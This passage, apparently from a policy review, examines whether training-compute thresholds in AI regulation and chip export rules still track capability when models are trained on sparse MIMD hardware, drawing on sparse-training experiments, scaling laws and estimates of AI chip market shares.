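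Better wording in a law can close the gap already noted for integer chips such as Loihi, but sparsity causes a problem that is harder to fix. Even if the law counts every kind of operation, a network that skips most of its arithmetic may have a much lower total than a dense network of equal ability. Ranking the two by total would then wrongly place the sparse network below the dense one.

This second problem also affects machines that Kashif and colleagues do not discuss, such as Graphcore's IPU and the Cerebras wafer. "Inapplicable" is too strong a word for those, because they do ordinary floating-point arithmetic on the nonzero values and an engineer can count the operations. But $10^{25}$ of those operations may not indicate the same capability as $10^{25}$ on a GPU.

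Kashif and colleagues also point out that some neuromorphic chips keep adjusting their weights during use, based on the data they receive. A training-compute threshold depends on training having an end. The European count stops when a model is released, so it seems to exclude any later learning.

Their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion, at least for training. The benchmark they rely on, from IBM's NorthPole chip, measured a trained model generating text. They also describe FLOP thresholds as limits on operations per second, but the European and Californian thresholds count operations over a whole training run. A large number of slow chips can therefore still execute $10^{25}$ operations if they run for long enough.

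Similarly, peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth are useful for comparing chips only if chips with similar ratings train models at similar speeds. This is roughly true of GPUs and TPUs. But processors that skip zeros can run far above or below their rated speed, and DRAM bandwidth is a poor measure of a chip that works from SRAM. On this view, no single figure is enough to rank such different designs, and a model trained on unfamiliar chips could match frontier models even though its hardware stayed below every limit.

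A lack of comparability alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a rating can be too high or too low. A shortage of memory, for instance, could cancel out whatever a sparse chip gains from skipping zeros. A regulator has reason to worry only if the rating is far too low for chips that developers use to train capable models.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) directly contradicts the claim that operation counts do not carry over between machines. Hooker criticises thresholds on other grounds but considers FLOP attractive because the number of operations is the same on any hardware. This is right for a dense network, but for a sparse one it is true only of the dense-equivalent compute, not of the executed compute.

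### Compute still works as a first filter

The fullest defence of thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, reach much the same position from the legal side. (Heim is an author of both, so they are not independent voices.) Their case runs as follows:

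1. Training compute correlates with a model's loss, which is its error on the data. Loss correlates with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.
2. Regulators need an early and cheap way to decide which models to examine. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, cloud providers can verify it without seeing the model, and with a given algorithm a developer cannot cut it without losing capability.
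3. Measures that track risk more closely are worse in these respects. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test, have no standard method, and are open to manipulation, for instance by a developer who makes a model underperform on purpose.
4. A crude measure is acceptable if crossing the line leads mainly to notification and closer examination. The results of that examination should then determine which safeguards the model needs.
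5. Better algorithms will reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but probably gradually, which gives regulators time to revise the threshold.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter and should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. They cite the EU's Digital Services Act as one of the laws that already use simple numbers this way. It requires an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks it creates.

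The filter also leaves out small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the hardware for a run of $10^{25}$ operations would cost about $7 million, and for $10^{26}$ about $70 million, assuming a low price of $1.80 per hour for an H100. Few universities or start-ups could spend that much on one run. But the estimate is for GPUs, and a machine that trained an equally capable model for a tenth of the price would make it easier for small developers to produce a risky model.

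Heim and Koessler want regulators to review the threshold at least every couple of months. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could let an agency change the threshold first and take public comments afterwards. Revision has been slower than either proposal envisions, and Europe's threshold has not changed since the 2024 Act.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, also gives an empirical argument for the filter. It points out that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The article was written when GPT-4 was current, so the models it describes were trained on dense-matrix hardware. The pattern among those models doesn't establish whether compute would also identify the frontier among a mix of dense and sparse runs.

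The argument so far is Heim and Koessler's own. They also define training compute as operations of any kind, which helps with unusual chips, and for this reason they advise the EU to drop its reference to floating-point operations. Treating sparse hardware as just another efficiency gain extends their argument and raises some difficulties.

Whether an efficiency gain justifies lowering a compute threshold depends on the kind of gain. Heim and Koessler distinguish algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the operations needed for a given capability, from computational price-performance, which makes each operation cheaper. Algorithmic gains are a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper operations allow more developers to afford enough compute to reach it, but they don't change the relationship between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler therefore suspect that the AI Act's mention of "increased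 hardware efficiency" as a reason to amend the threshold reflects a misunderstanding.

Sparse hardware could fit either category, depending on how the developer counts compute. If the developer reports dense-equivalent compute, the chip appears to perform operations more cheaply. If the developer reports executed compute, the same run appears to need fewer operations, which looks like algorithmic progress. In that case the phrase in the Act makes more sense than Heim and Koessler allow, because a new chip can make it worthwhile to train networks that reach a given capability with fewer counted operations.

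The size of the gain matters too. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, and argue that at this pace the exact details of the counting method are not critical. Their growth rate gives a rough scale for sparse savings. Suppose, generously, that a network with 1% of its weights nonzero could match a dense network with the same total number of parameters, trained on the same number of tokens. If the pattern of zeros stays fixed, training executes a hundredth of the operations. That is equivalent to

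$$\frac{\log 100}{\log 4} \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

of growth. If the pattern changes at every step, as in the method of Gao and colleagues, the saving is only a factor of 2.9, or about nine months of growth. An annual review could cope with the smaller saving. A hundredfold saving that arrived with one generation of chips would be the kind of abrupt break that Heim and Koessler do not expect.

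A safety margin would help if sparsity saves an intermediate amount of compute. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for some duties, because improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about tenfold. The savings from a sparse run could use up that whole buffer, leaving none for the later improvements it was meant to cover.

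Outside verification also becomes harder. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can approximate the number of operations they executed by estimating utilisation. The provider would also need to know what share of the weights was nonzero and how often the sparsity pattern changed to work out the dense-equivalent figure. Defenders of thresholds rely on providers not needing to see such details of the model.

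The most serious difficulty concerns models that never reach the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds partly on the grounds that mistakes do little harm, since a registration rule that covers too many models only makes some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. It adds that until governments can evaluate models well themselves, compute and cost may be "the only tenable proxy available". The paperwork argument is persuasive for thresholds that cover too much, but sparse hardware could lead to the opposite mistake, in which a capable model falls below the threshold and nobody examines it. The case for thresholds as a first filter is therefore stronger in Europe, where the Commission can still designate such a model, than in California.

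Regulators also have a reason to raise thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP and 81 above $10^{26}$ by the end of 2028. An agency with too few staff to examine them all might raise its threshold, and more of the capable sparse models could then fall below it. Heim and Koessler recognise this dilemma for ordinary algorithmic progress, which can justify both lowering a threshold to keep up with capability and raising it to limit the burden.

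The defence is weaker when extended to export controls. Heim and Koessler defend using a compute count to decide when to start an examination. An export rating can come close to deciding the outcome, since chips at or above the limits for China still face a presumption of denial. No later evaluation of a model corrects a wrong rating.

### Compute was already a weak trigger

Hooker wrote her essay as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language-model company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes much of the same case to policymakers and draws heavily on her essay, so the two are not independent evidence.

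Their first premise is that compute is an unreliable guide to capability. Better data, distillation and fine-tuning improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. Hooker tracked the best models of up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard and found that their average score rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. She also notes that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

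These comparisons are of model size, not compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. Under the 6-operations rule, their training compute was about $7 \times 10^{23}$ and $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP respectively, a roughly fivefold difference. The example still supports Hooker, but much less strongly.

The second premise is that capability is an unreliable guide to risk. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

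Hooker adds that a new architecture can make any threshold irrelevant by changing what developers can get from a given amount of compute, as convolutional networks and transformers did. Sparse networks on MIMD processors could be the next such change, though this extends her argument. Cohere's primer also cites research in which a large share of a network's weights could be removed without affecting performance. This suggests that dense training uses many operations on weights the finished model does not need, but it does not show that a developer could have left those weights out from the start.

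Both authors also object to vague counting rules. For mixture-of-experts models, Hooker recommends including the FLOP of all experts, since they all contribute to the result. This could mean counting only the operations each expert performed, which gives the executed compute, or counting every expert as if it processed every token, which includes operations that no chip performed. For a sparse network, it is similarly unclear whether to count skipped operations on zeros.

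Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither she nor Cohere wants to discard compute altogether. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves with the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures. Cohere suggests considering benchmark results, the setting in which a model operates and the number of people it may affect.

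Later work has added objections that apply to any hardware. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could match one above it by using more compute to answer each question. A law could count that compute too, but a model's legal status would then depend on how people use it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic efficiency the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance, and notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training.

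Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misrepresents existing rules, which use compute mainly to trigger scrutiny. They accept that post-training improvements can be large but doubt that these let a model skip several generations of scaling. Their reply is fairly convincing for Europe, where Annex XIII already lists many of the criteria the critics want, but less so for California, whose definition depends on compute alone.

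The critics' remedy, capability testing, is attractive for sparse hardware because a test gives the same result whichever chip trained the model. But a regulator has to know that the model exists and wait until there is something to test. Exporters also can't rate a chip by testing models, so capability tests can't replace TPP or chip tracking.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six points, most of which evidence can help to settle:

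- Does sparse training pay at scale? If sparse networks lose too much accuracy, or the chips lose their savings to communication and idle cores, existing measures keep most of their meaning.
- Will frontier training move to these machines? The first-filter defence can survive a slow move, because regulators would have time to revise their thresholds. A sudden one would favour Kashif and colleagues.
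- What does a sparse run register against a threshold? Executed and dense-equivalent compute can put the same model on opposite sides of the line.
- How do the export formulas rate the chips? A dense rating may understate a sparse processor's usefulness and still be high enough to bring it under control.
- Can anyone find and count the machines? Outside verification depends on knowing where they are as well as what they can do.
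- Is there a better unit? Kashif and colleagues propose energy per output, among other measures, while Heim and Koessler doubt that the alternatives they examined are ready to replace compute as a first filter.

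## Experiments in training sparse networks on MIMD processors

A sparse network that needs a quarter of a dense network's operations may train less than four times as fast, and it may be less accurate after training. Most experiments have tested only part of this.

### Spiking networks on the IPU

Finkbeiner and colleagues found the largest speed advantage. They trained spiking networks on Graphcore's IPU 5 to 10 times as fast as on Nvidia's A100, and up to 38 times as fast at higher levels of activation sparsity. The networks learned to classify short recordings of spoken digits (SHD), handwritten digits (N-MNIST) and hand gestures (DVSGesture), all from public datasets. The last two datasets come from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of whole frames, so most of the input is empty.

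The standard network had 2,944 neurons in fully connected layers, two for each of the IPU's tiles. On N-MNIST, with a single hidden layer, that makes about 6 million weights. Each neuron, its weights and their gradients stayed on the same tile throughout the run, so the tiles exchanged little besides lists of the neurons that had fired. The lists also included neurons that had come close to firing, because leaving them out would have made the gradients from the backward pass inaccurate.

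The researchers used two artificial settings to estimate bounds on the speed. For an approximate lower bound, they forced every neuron to fire, which filled the lists to the cap they had set. For an upper bound, they left the networks with random initial weights, and activity faded in the deeper layers. On N-MNIST, averaged over the runs that capped activity at 10% or less, the IPU processed 14,720 recordings of 100 time steps each per second, about 14 times as many as the A100, which processed 1,020.

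The 38-fold figure seems to come from a less realistic test. The paper gives 30- to 40-fold gains for networks with 16 neurons per tile. The researchers cut the recordings to 10 time steps and switched to a simpler optimiser to fit those networks into memory.

The GPU baseline was respectable as software but badly matched to the chip. The A100 ran a dense version of the same network in compiled TensorFlow code and used its Tensor Cores. At 1,020 recordings of 100 steps each, it computed 102,000 steps per second, which by the six-operations rule comes to

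$$102{,}000 \times 6 \times (6 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

That is about 2% of the A100's peak of 156 trillion operations per second in the number format used. The researchers saw no significant difference between the A100, the older V100 and a consumer card, the RTX 3090, which suggests that arithmetic was not the bottleneck. A spiking network has to finish one time step before starting the next, and with 48 recordings per batch, each step probably gave the GPU too little work to keep it busy. The measured ratio therefore combines the benefit of skipping zeros with the IPU's advantage on short sequential steps.

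A sparse GPU baseline would have helped to separate the two. Finkbeiner and colleagues wrote GPU code that copied their sparse method but used it only to test accuracy. In those tests, the sparse and dense networks reached similar accuracies, and the best result on each dataset came from a sparse network, although a few sparse runs failed to converge. The researchers conclude that the higher throughput directly shortens training. That is reasonable, since both programs do the same calculation, but the timing and accuracy were measured on different machines.

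Training scaled fairly well to larger systems. When the researchers spread the network over 16 IPUs and added layers in proportion, each step took 1.9 times as long as on one IPU, or 1.5 times with more neurons per tile. They report an overall slowdown of 1.4 times, so 16 IPUs do the work of about 11. Performance also depends heavily on software. Earlier studies of spiking networks on the IPU were inconclusive, and one found it slower than competing hardware, but none had tuned the code to keep neurons on their tiles or to exploit sparse activations.

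### What carries over to language models

Language models can have very sparse activations too. Most of their zeros occur in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. If these layers use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, many of their neurons output zero for a given token. *BitSparse* (2026) reports activation sparsity for two models that use a squared version of ReLU. In a model with 162 million parameters, sparsity rose quickly from about 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H, an already trained model with 8 billion parameters, it averaged 93% and barely varied between batches.

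However, a transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, without waiting for one time step to finish before starting the next. A GPU can therefore work on large matrix products and reach 40% utilisation rather than 2%. At 40%, the A100 in the spiking experiment would have been about 17 times as fast, which is more than the IPU's 14-fold lead. The comparison is rough, because larger batches would also have changed the IPU's speed, but it makes a 5- to 10-fold gain a poor guide to how much an IPU could speed up transformer training.

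Memory is another obstacle. Sixteen IPUs have about 14 GB of SRAM between them, enough for the 16-bit weights of a model with 7 billion parameters and nothing else. Finkbeiner and colleagues found memory a limit with networks a thousandth of that size. They showed that a MIMD processor can use scattered zeros to speed up training, but finding out how much faster a language model would train requires experiments on language models.

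### Sparse language models on Cerebras machines

Cerebras has tested weight sparsity on much larger models. Its staff took part in the three main studies, and the company itself measured the speeds given in those studies.

*SPDF* (2023), short for sparse pre-training and dense fine-tuning, covers GPT models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The team pre-trained them on the CS-2, the second-generation Cerebras machine, with up to 75% of the weights fixed at zero. It then trained all the weights when fine-tuning the models to summarise text and turn structured data into sentences.

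The larger model needed about 2.5 times fewer operations in pre-training, rather than four times fewer, because attention and the output layer stayed dense. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks. On the smaller model, though, dense fine-tuning did noticeably better than fine-tuning with the zeros in place, especially at 75% sparsity, so the sparse network had lost some ability that the extra weights restored. Equal scores on a few narrow tasks, each with its own fine-tuning, also do not show equal general capability. The only time saving the study reports is the speed-up of a single matrix multiplication.

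*Sparse-IFT* (2023) instead keeps the number of operations constant and uses the zeros to make the network wider. Doubling a layer's width quadruples its weights, so if 75% of them are zero, the layer needs as many operations as before. If the wider network is more accurate, its developer gets a better model from the same executed compute. The paper reports a gain of 3.5 percentage points on the ImageNet dataset for ResNet-18, a small image classifier. For a small GPT model, which the team pre-trained on the CS-2, the gain was only 0.9 points across a set of language benchmarks.

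The gap between those two results is consistent with a warning in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023). Dense networks soon stop improving on a dataset like ImageNet, which makes sparse ones look good. Language models trained on huge datasets keep improving throughout training, so a sparse model is compared with a much stronger dense one.

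The third study, *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024), started from Llama-2 7B, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Researchers from Cerebras, the software company Neural Magic and the research institute IST Austria removed some of the model's weights and retrained the rest on the CS-3, Cerebras's current machine. They went first to 50% sparsity and then to 70%, using roughly 150 billion tokens of retraining in all. According to the paper, the 70%-sparse model fully recovered the original's accuracy on tasks for which both were fine-tuned.

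The retraining saved no training compute, because the dense run had already taken place. If the zeros reduced the arithmetic in full proportion, it added about 3% to the operations in Meta's original run. The benefit was a model that is cheaper to serve. The paper claims a "tangible increase" in training performance, and its graph compares measured with theoretical speed-ups for one multiplication of two 12K-by-12K matrices. Cerebras says the two agree closely. If so, the wafer exploits unstructured zeros, which is difficult on GPUs. But a speed-up over dense arithmetic on the same wafer doesn't establish that the wafer trains a sparse model faster, or for less money, than a cluster of GPUs trains a dense one.

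### Sparse training on GPUs

GPU programmers have also become better at skipping zeros. In *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (2020), Gale, Zaharia and colleagues wrote kernels, small programs that run on the GPU, for weight matrices with scattered zeros. These reached 27% of the V100's peak 32-bit throughput and ran sparse transformers and image networks 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as dense ones. However, the comparison used the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues found that unstructured weight sparsity is faster than dense computation on Tensor Cores only when more than about 99% of the weights are zero.

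More recent work focuses on activations, which can reach such levels. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used about 99% activation sparsity to make training up to 21.9% faster on Nvidia's H100. The team, from Nvidia and the Japanese company Sakana AI, got that many zeros by using ReLU and adding a small penalty on the size of the activations. Without the penalty, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each feed-forward block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were active. At the penalty strength they recommend, the average fell below 30.

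Most current language models use feed-forward blocks with three weight matrices. The first computes a gate, the second computes values that the gate multiplies, and the third returns the result to the original width. Where the gate is zero, the corresponding parts of the other two matrices have no effect on the output. Cetin and colleagues compute the gate densely on the Tensor Cores and pack its nonzero values into a compact form before they leave the processor, which avoids a separate pass through memory. Tokens with few active neurons then go through a sparse calculation, and the rest go back to the Tensor Cores as dense rows.

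The gains grew with the size of the model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Mean task accuracy, dense | Mean task accuracy, sparse | Change in training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +21.9% |

The largest model also processed more text per step than its dense counterpart, because sparse activations take up less memory. Part of the 21.9% may come from this difference.

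The saving in operations was much larger than the saving in time. Training a dense block takes nine matrix products of equal size, three forward and six backward. In the sparse version only the gate's forward product stays dense, and at 99% sparsity the other eight together cost less than a tenth of one product. The block therefore executes about 12% of the dense arithmetic. If such blocks account for two thirds of a model's operations, the whole training step executes

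$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.12 \approx 0.41$$

of the dense total. That is 2.4 times fewer operations, for a training run only 1.22 times as fast. Executed and dense-equivalent compute can thus diverge on ordinary GPUs as well.

By the same arithmetic, a MIMD processor that exploited every zero perfectly would train these models at most 2.4 times as fast as dense hardware of equal speed, because attention and the gate stay dense. In much larger models, where the feed-forward share rises above 80%, the limit is about 3.4. Irregular sparsity would also make this speedup harder to achieve. Cetin and colleagues found that the busiest tokens in a layer often had more than ten times the average number of active neurons, which is awkward for a machine like the IPU that needs fixed-size arrays.

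A small loss of quality may also not show up in task accuracy. Cetin and colleagues call an increase in training loss of up to 2% negligible. But in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, loss is proportional to compute raised to a power of about −0.05, so on that curve a 2% increase in loss would be equivalent to training with about a third less compute. This would more than cancel a 22% speed-up. The models in the table had a milder penalty than the one at the 2% limit, so their loss probably rose by less.

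Other groups change the network to suit the GPU. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) notes that more than 90% of activations can be zero without much harm. These zeros don't normally fall in the pattern that Nvidia's sparse units require, so the paper introduces an activation function that produces this pattern by choosing which neurons to use, much as a mixture-of-experts model chooses its blocks. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) reports larger gains in running trained models. At 90% activation sparsity, the feed-forward layers of a 5.8-billion-parameter model ran 2.06 times as fast on a GPU. Developers of sparse models therefore have less reason to leave GPUs than the 2020 benchmarks suggested, at least when the sparsity is in the activations.

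### Compute saved at equal loss

The experiments so far compare a sparse network with one dense network. A regulator would rather know how much compute a dense network of equal quality would have needed, which scaling laws can estimate. Frantar and colleagues fitted the first such law for weight sparsity. They trained 112 image models and 48 T5-type language models. The language models had 1.3 million to 85 million nonzero weights and trained on up to about 65 billion tokens. Each network started dense, and the researchers gradually removed its smallest weights between a quarter and three quarters of the way through training, until 50%, 75% or 87.5% of the weights were gone.

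With $S$ for the share of zeros, $N$ for the number of nonzero weights and $D$ for the amount of training data, the loss follows

$$L(S,N,D) = \frac{a_S(1-S)^{b_S} + c_S}{N^{b_N}} + \frac{K}{D^{b_D}} + c.$$

The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the runs. Sparsity appears only in the numerator of the first fraction, so it multiplies the effect of model size by a constant and does not change the effect of data. The law's prediction was also close to the actual loss of a 2.3-billion-parameter model, which they pruned to 75% sparsity and kept out of the fit.

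A sparse language model with three quarters of its weights at zero performs like a dense one with 2.16 times as many weights as its nonzeros, trained on the same data. If a perfect machine could train that network sparse from start to finish, it would save a factor of 2.16. But the networks in this study were dense for the first quarter of training, and the early operations count too. Frantar and colleagues give a formula for the operations a run executes if the hardware exploits every zero as soon as it appears, as a multiple of the cost of a dense network with $N$ weights:

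$$c_{\text{mul}}(S) = \frac{0.25 + 0.50\,(1 - 0.75\,S)}{1-S} + 0.25$$

Dividing the equivalent dense size by this cost gives the compute saved at equal loss and equal data.

| Zeros at the end | Equivalent dense size | Executed compute | Saving at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 N | 1.38 | 1.16-fold |
| 75% | 2.16 N | 2.13 | 1.02-fold |
| 87.5% | 2.63 N | 3.63 | none, costs 38% more |

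With this recipe, even perfect sparse hardware saves very little training compute. A developer who could fix the pattern of zeros at the start without losing accuracy would save up to the factor in the second column. *SPDF* fixed its pattern at the start, but its network needed the missing weights back for fine-tuning. Frantar and colleagues think better methods could improve their constants significantly, so sparse training could achieve more than the table shows. Still, the table makes the hundredfold saving in the earlier calculation look very unlikely. That calculation assumed that a sparse network could match a dense one with the same total number of weights, whereas here a 75%-sparse network performs like a dense one with about half that many. Adding more zeros brings quickly diminishing returns, and the results sometimes got worse when the researchers kept only one weight in 64.

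Regular patterns, which suit GPUs, gain even less at high sparsity. Keeping two weights in every four was worth 1.56 times the dense size, about the same as 50% unstructured sparsity. Keeping one in four raised that to only 1.62, compared with 2.16 for 75% unstructured sparsity. This gap is one of the better arguments for hardware that can handle scattered zeros.

Cerebras had reported a much larger advantage in 2022, when a pruned GPT-like model matched a dense model with about five times as many nonzero parameters. Frantar and colleagues point out that the sparse model had received more than five times as much data. Their law predicts that a sparse model would do better with that much more data, so the Cerebras result doesn't contradict theirs, but it gives little indication of how much compute sparsity saves.

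Longer training favours sparsity. The Chinchilla point is the ratio of training data to parameters that gives a dense model the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. For a language model that must end up with a fixed number of nonzero weights, 50% sparsity becomes the best choice at less than three times the Chinchilla amount of training if the hardware can exploit the zeros, and at about 70 times if it cannot. This mainly benefits developers who want a small model that is cheap to run and will train it for a long time. If a good dense model already exists, pruning it to 50% or 75% sparsity takes less than a quarter as much additional data as sparsifying from scratch, which supports the Llama team's route.

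Activation sparsity seems to obey a law of similar shape. *Q-Sparse* (2024) gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and a share $S$ of inactive ones, trained on a fixed amount of data, as

$$L(N,S) = E + \frac{A(S)}{N^{\alpha}}, \qquad A(S) = B + C\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{1-S}\right),$$

where $E$, $B$, $C$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The penalty $A(S)$ climbs steeply as $S$ approaches 1, but the exponent on model size stays the same. In both laws a sparse network is therefore worth a fixed multiple of a dense one at every scale. A saving that is modest in a small experiment should stay modest in a frontier run, if the laws hold that far.

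### Efficiency gains that need no new hardware

Better methods and data have been reducing the compute needed for a given capability on ordinary chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI's earlier work estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed a fourfold improvement per year in 2025, and a study of prices for open models estimated about threefold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives a higher best guess of tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to 50-fold.

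The 2.16-fold saving that sparsity could bring under ideal conditions equals about eight months of ordinary progress at a rate of threefold a year, or four months at tenfold a year. The 1.16-fold saving from the pruning recipe at 50% sparsity equals less than two months even at the slower rate.

Sparsity looks somewhat better against the slower estimates of progress in training efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of those years, and trained models with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year, and the ideal saving from sparsity would equal about 15 months of progress. However, their experiments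 were tiny by current standards, and some improvements matter more at scale. Epoch AI cites a comparison in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. The sparse scaling laws do not predict that the advantage of sparsity grows with compute in this way.

The newest data suggest that change is getting faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pre-training losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The losses were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to this record of 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about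 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Loss also falls when a developer trains with more compute, so this is not a sevenfold gain in efficiency. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that two years of research then produced gains at about the same time, when the company could also draw on unused computing capacity. That explanation seems at least as plausible as a lasting change of pace.

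Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, questions the measurements because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens partway through the series, possibly without correcting for it. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pre-training losses despite being nearly three years apart, which Mowshowitz takes to mean that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Loss alone may therefore be a poor way to judge sparse networks.

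Software gains and savings from sparse hardware can also multiply. A developer with a threefold gain from better software and a twofold saving from sparse hardware would need a sixth of the compute. On current evidence, most of that reduction would come from the software, which would also work on the GPUs developers already own.

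## How much frontier training runs on such machines

Nobody has publicly reported training a frontier model on sparse MIMD hardware. GPUs, TPUs and similar chips supply nearly all of the world's AI computing power, and the companies that built MIMD processors for training found few customers for that purpose. Demand for one of these designs has surged since late 2025, but mainly for running already-trained models.

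### Shares of AI computing power

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each large designer has sold, using company accounts, analysts' figures and media reports. To add up different chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The peak for Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

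The totals below sum the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others, and run to autumn 2025.

| Designer | H100-equivalents sold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 million | 63% |
| Google | 3.1 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 1.9 million | 10% |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% |
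| Huawei | 0.7 million | 4% |

Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon, which rest on indirect evidence and limited analyst coverage.

All five companies sell dense-matrix hardware. Nvidia and AMD make GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are systolic arrays, and Huawei's Ascend chips do most of their arithmetic in matrix units. The biggest recent shift is towards TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

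Epoch AI says the five designers account for the "large majority" of global capacity but gives no figure for the rest. Its data do not cover Cerebras, Graphcore or Groq. For Cerebras, though, a contract with OpenAI allows a rough estimate. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which Cerebras is to deliver between 2026 and 2028. Xie and colleagues put the power draw of one wafer at 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts can supply at most 30,000 wafers. They put a wafer's dense speed at 15.6 quadrillion operations per second, at either 16 or 8 bits, which is 7.9 times the H100's 8-bit speed. The whole contract is then worth at most

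$$30{,}000 \times 7.9 \approx 237{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}.$$

Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic of chip shipments, shows that the five designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. The contract equals about 5% of that quarter's supply.

Xie and colleagues also expect Cerebras to need about ten times as many servers by 2028 as it had ever shipped. That would mean it had shipped around 3,000 wafers, or 24,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so Cerebras's share would be roughly 0.1%.

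H100-equivalents count dense operations, so they may understate the capacity of a machine that skips operations on zeros. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second, assuming the wafer can skip seven of every eight operations. At that speed, the OpenAI contract would amount to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, still slightly less than Broadcom's TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026.

But a tiny market share doesn't rule out a large training run. If 30,000 wafers could all work on one model at 40% utilisation, they would deliver about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s and reach California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in about six days. Whether such a run is likely depends on what developers use the wafers for and how well they work together.

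### The hardware behind known frontier models

Developers of the newest models disclose little about their hardware, but what they have disclosed points to dense-matrix chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. xAI trains its Grok models on Nvidia GPUs, and OpenAI named Nvidia's GB200 systems as the training hardware for GPT-5.3-Codex.

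Google and Anthropic depend less on Nvidia. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, a survey on a personal website, lists TPUs as the training hardware for Gemini. It also reports that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs. Anthropic has described Amazon as its main training partner, so it probably uses Trainium for training as well.

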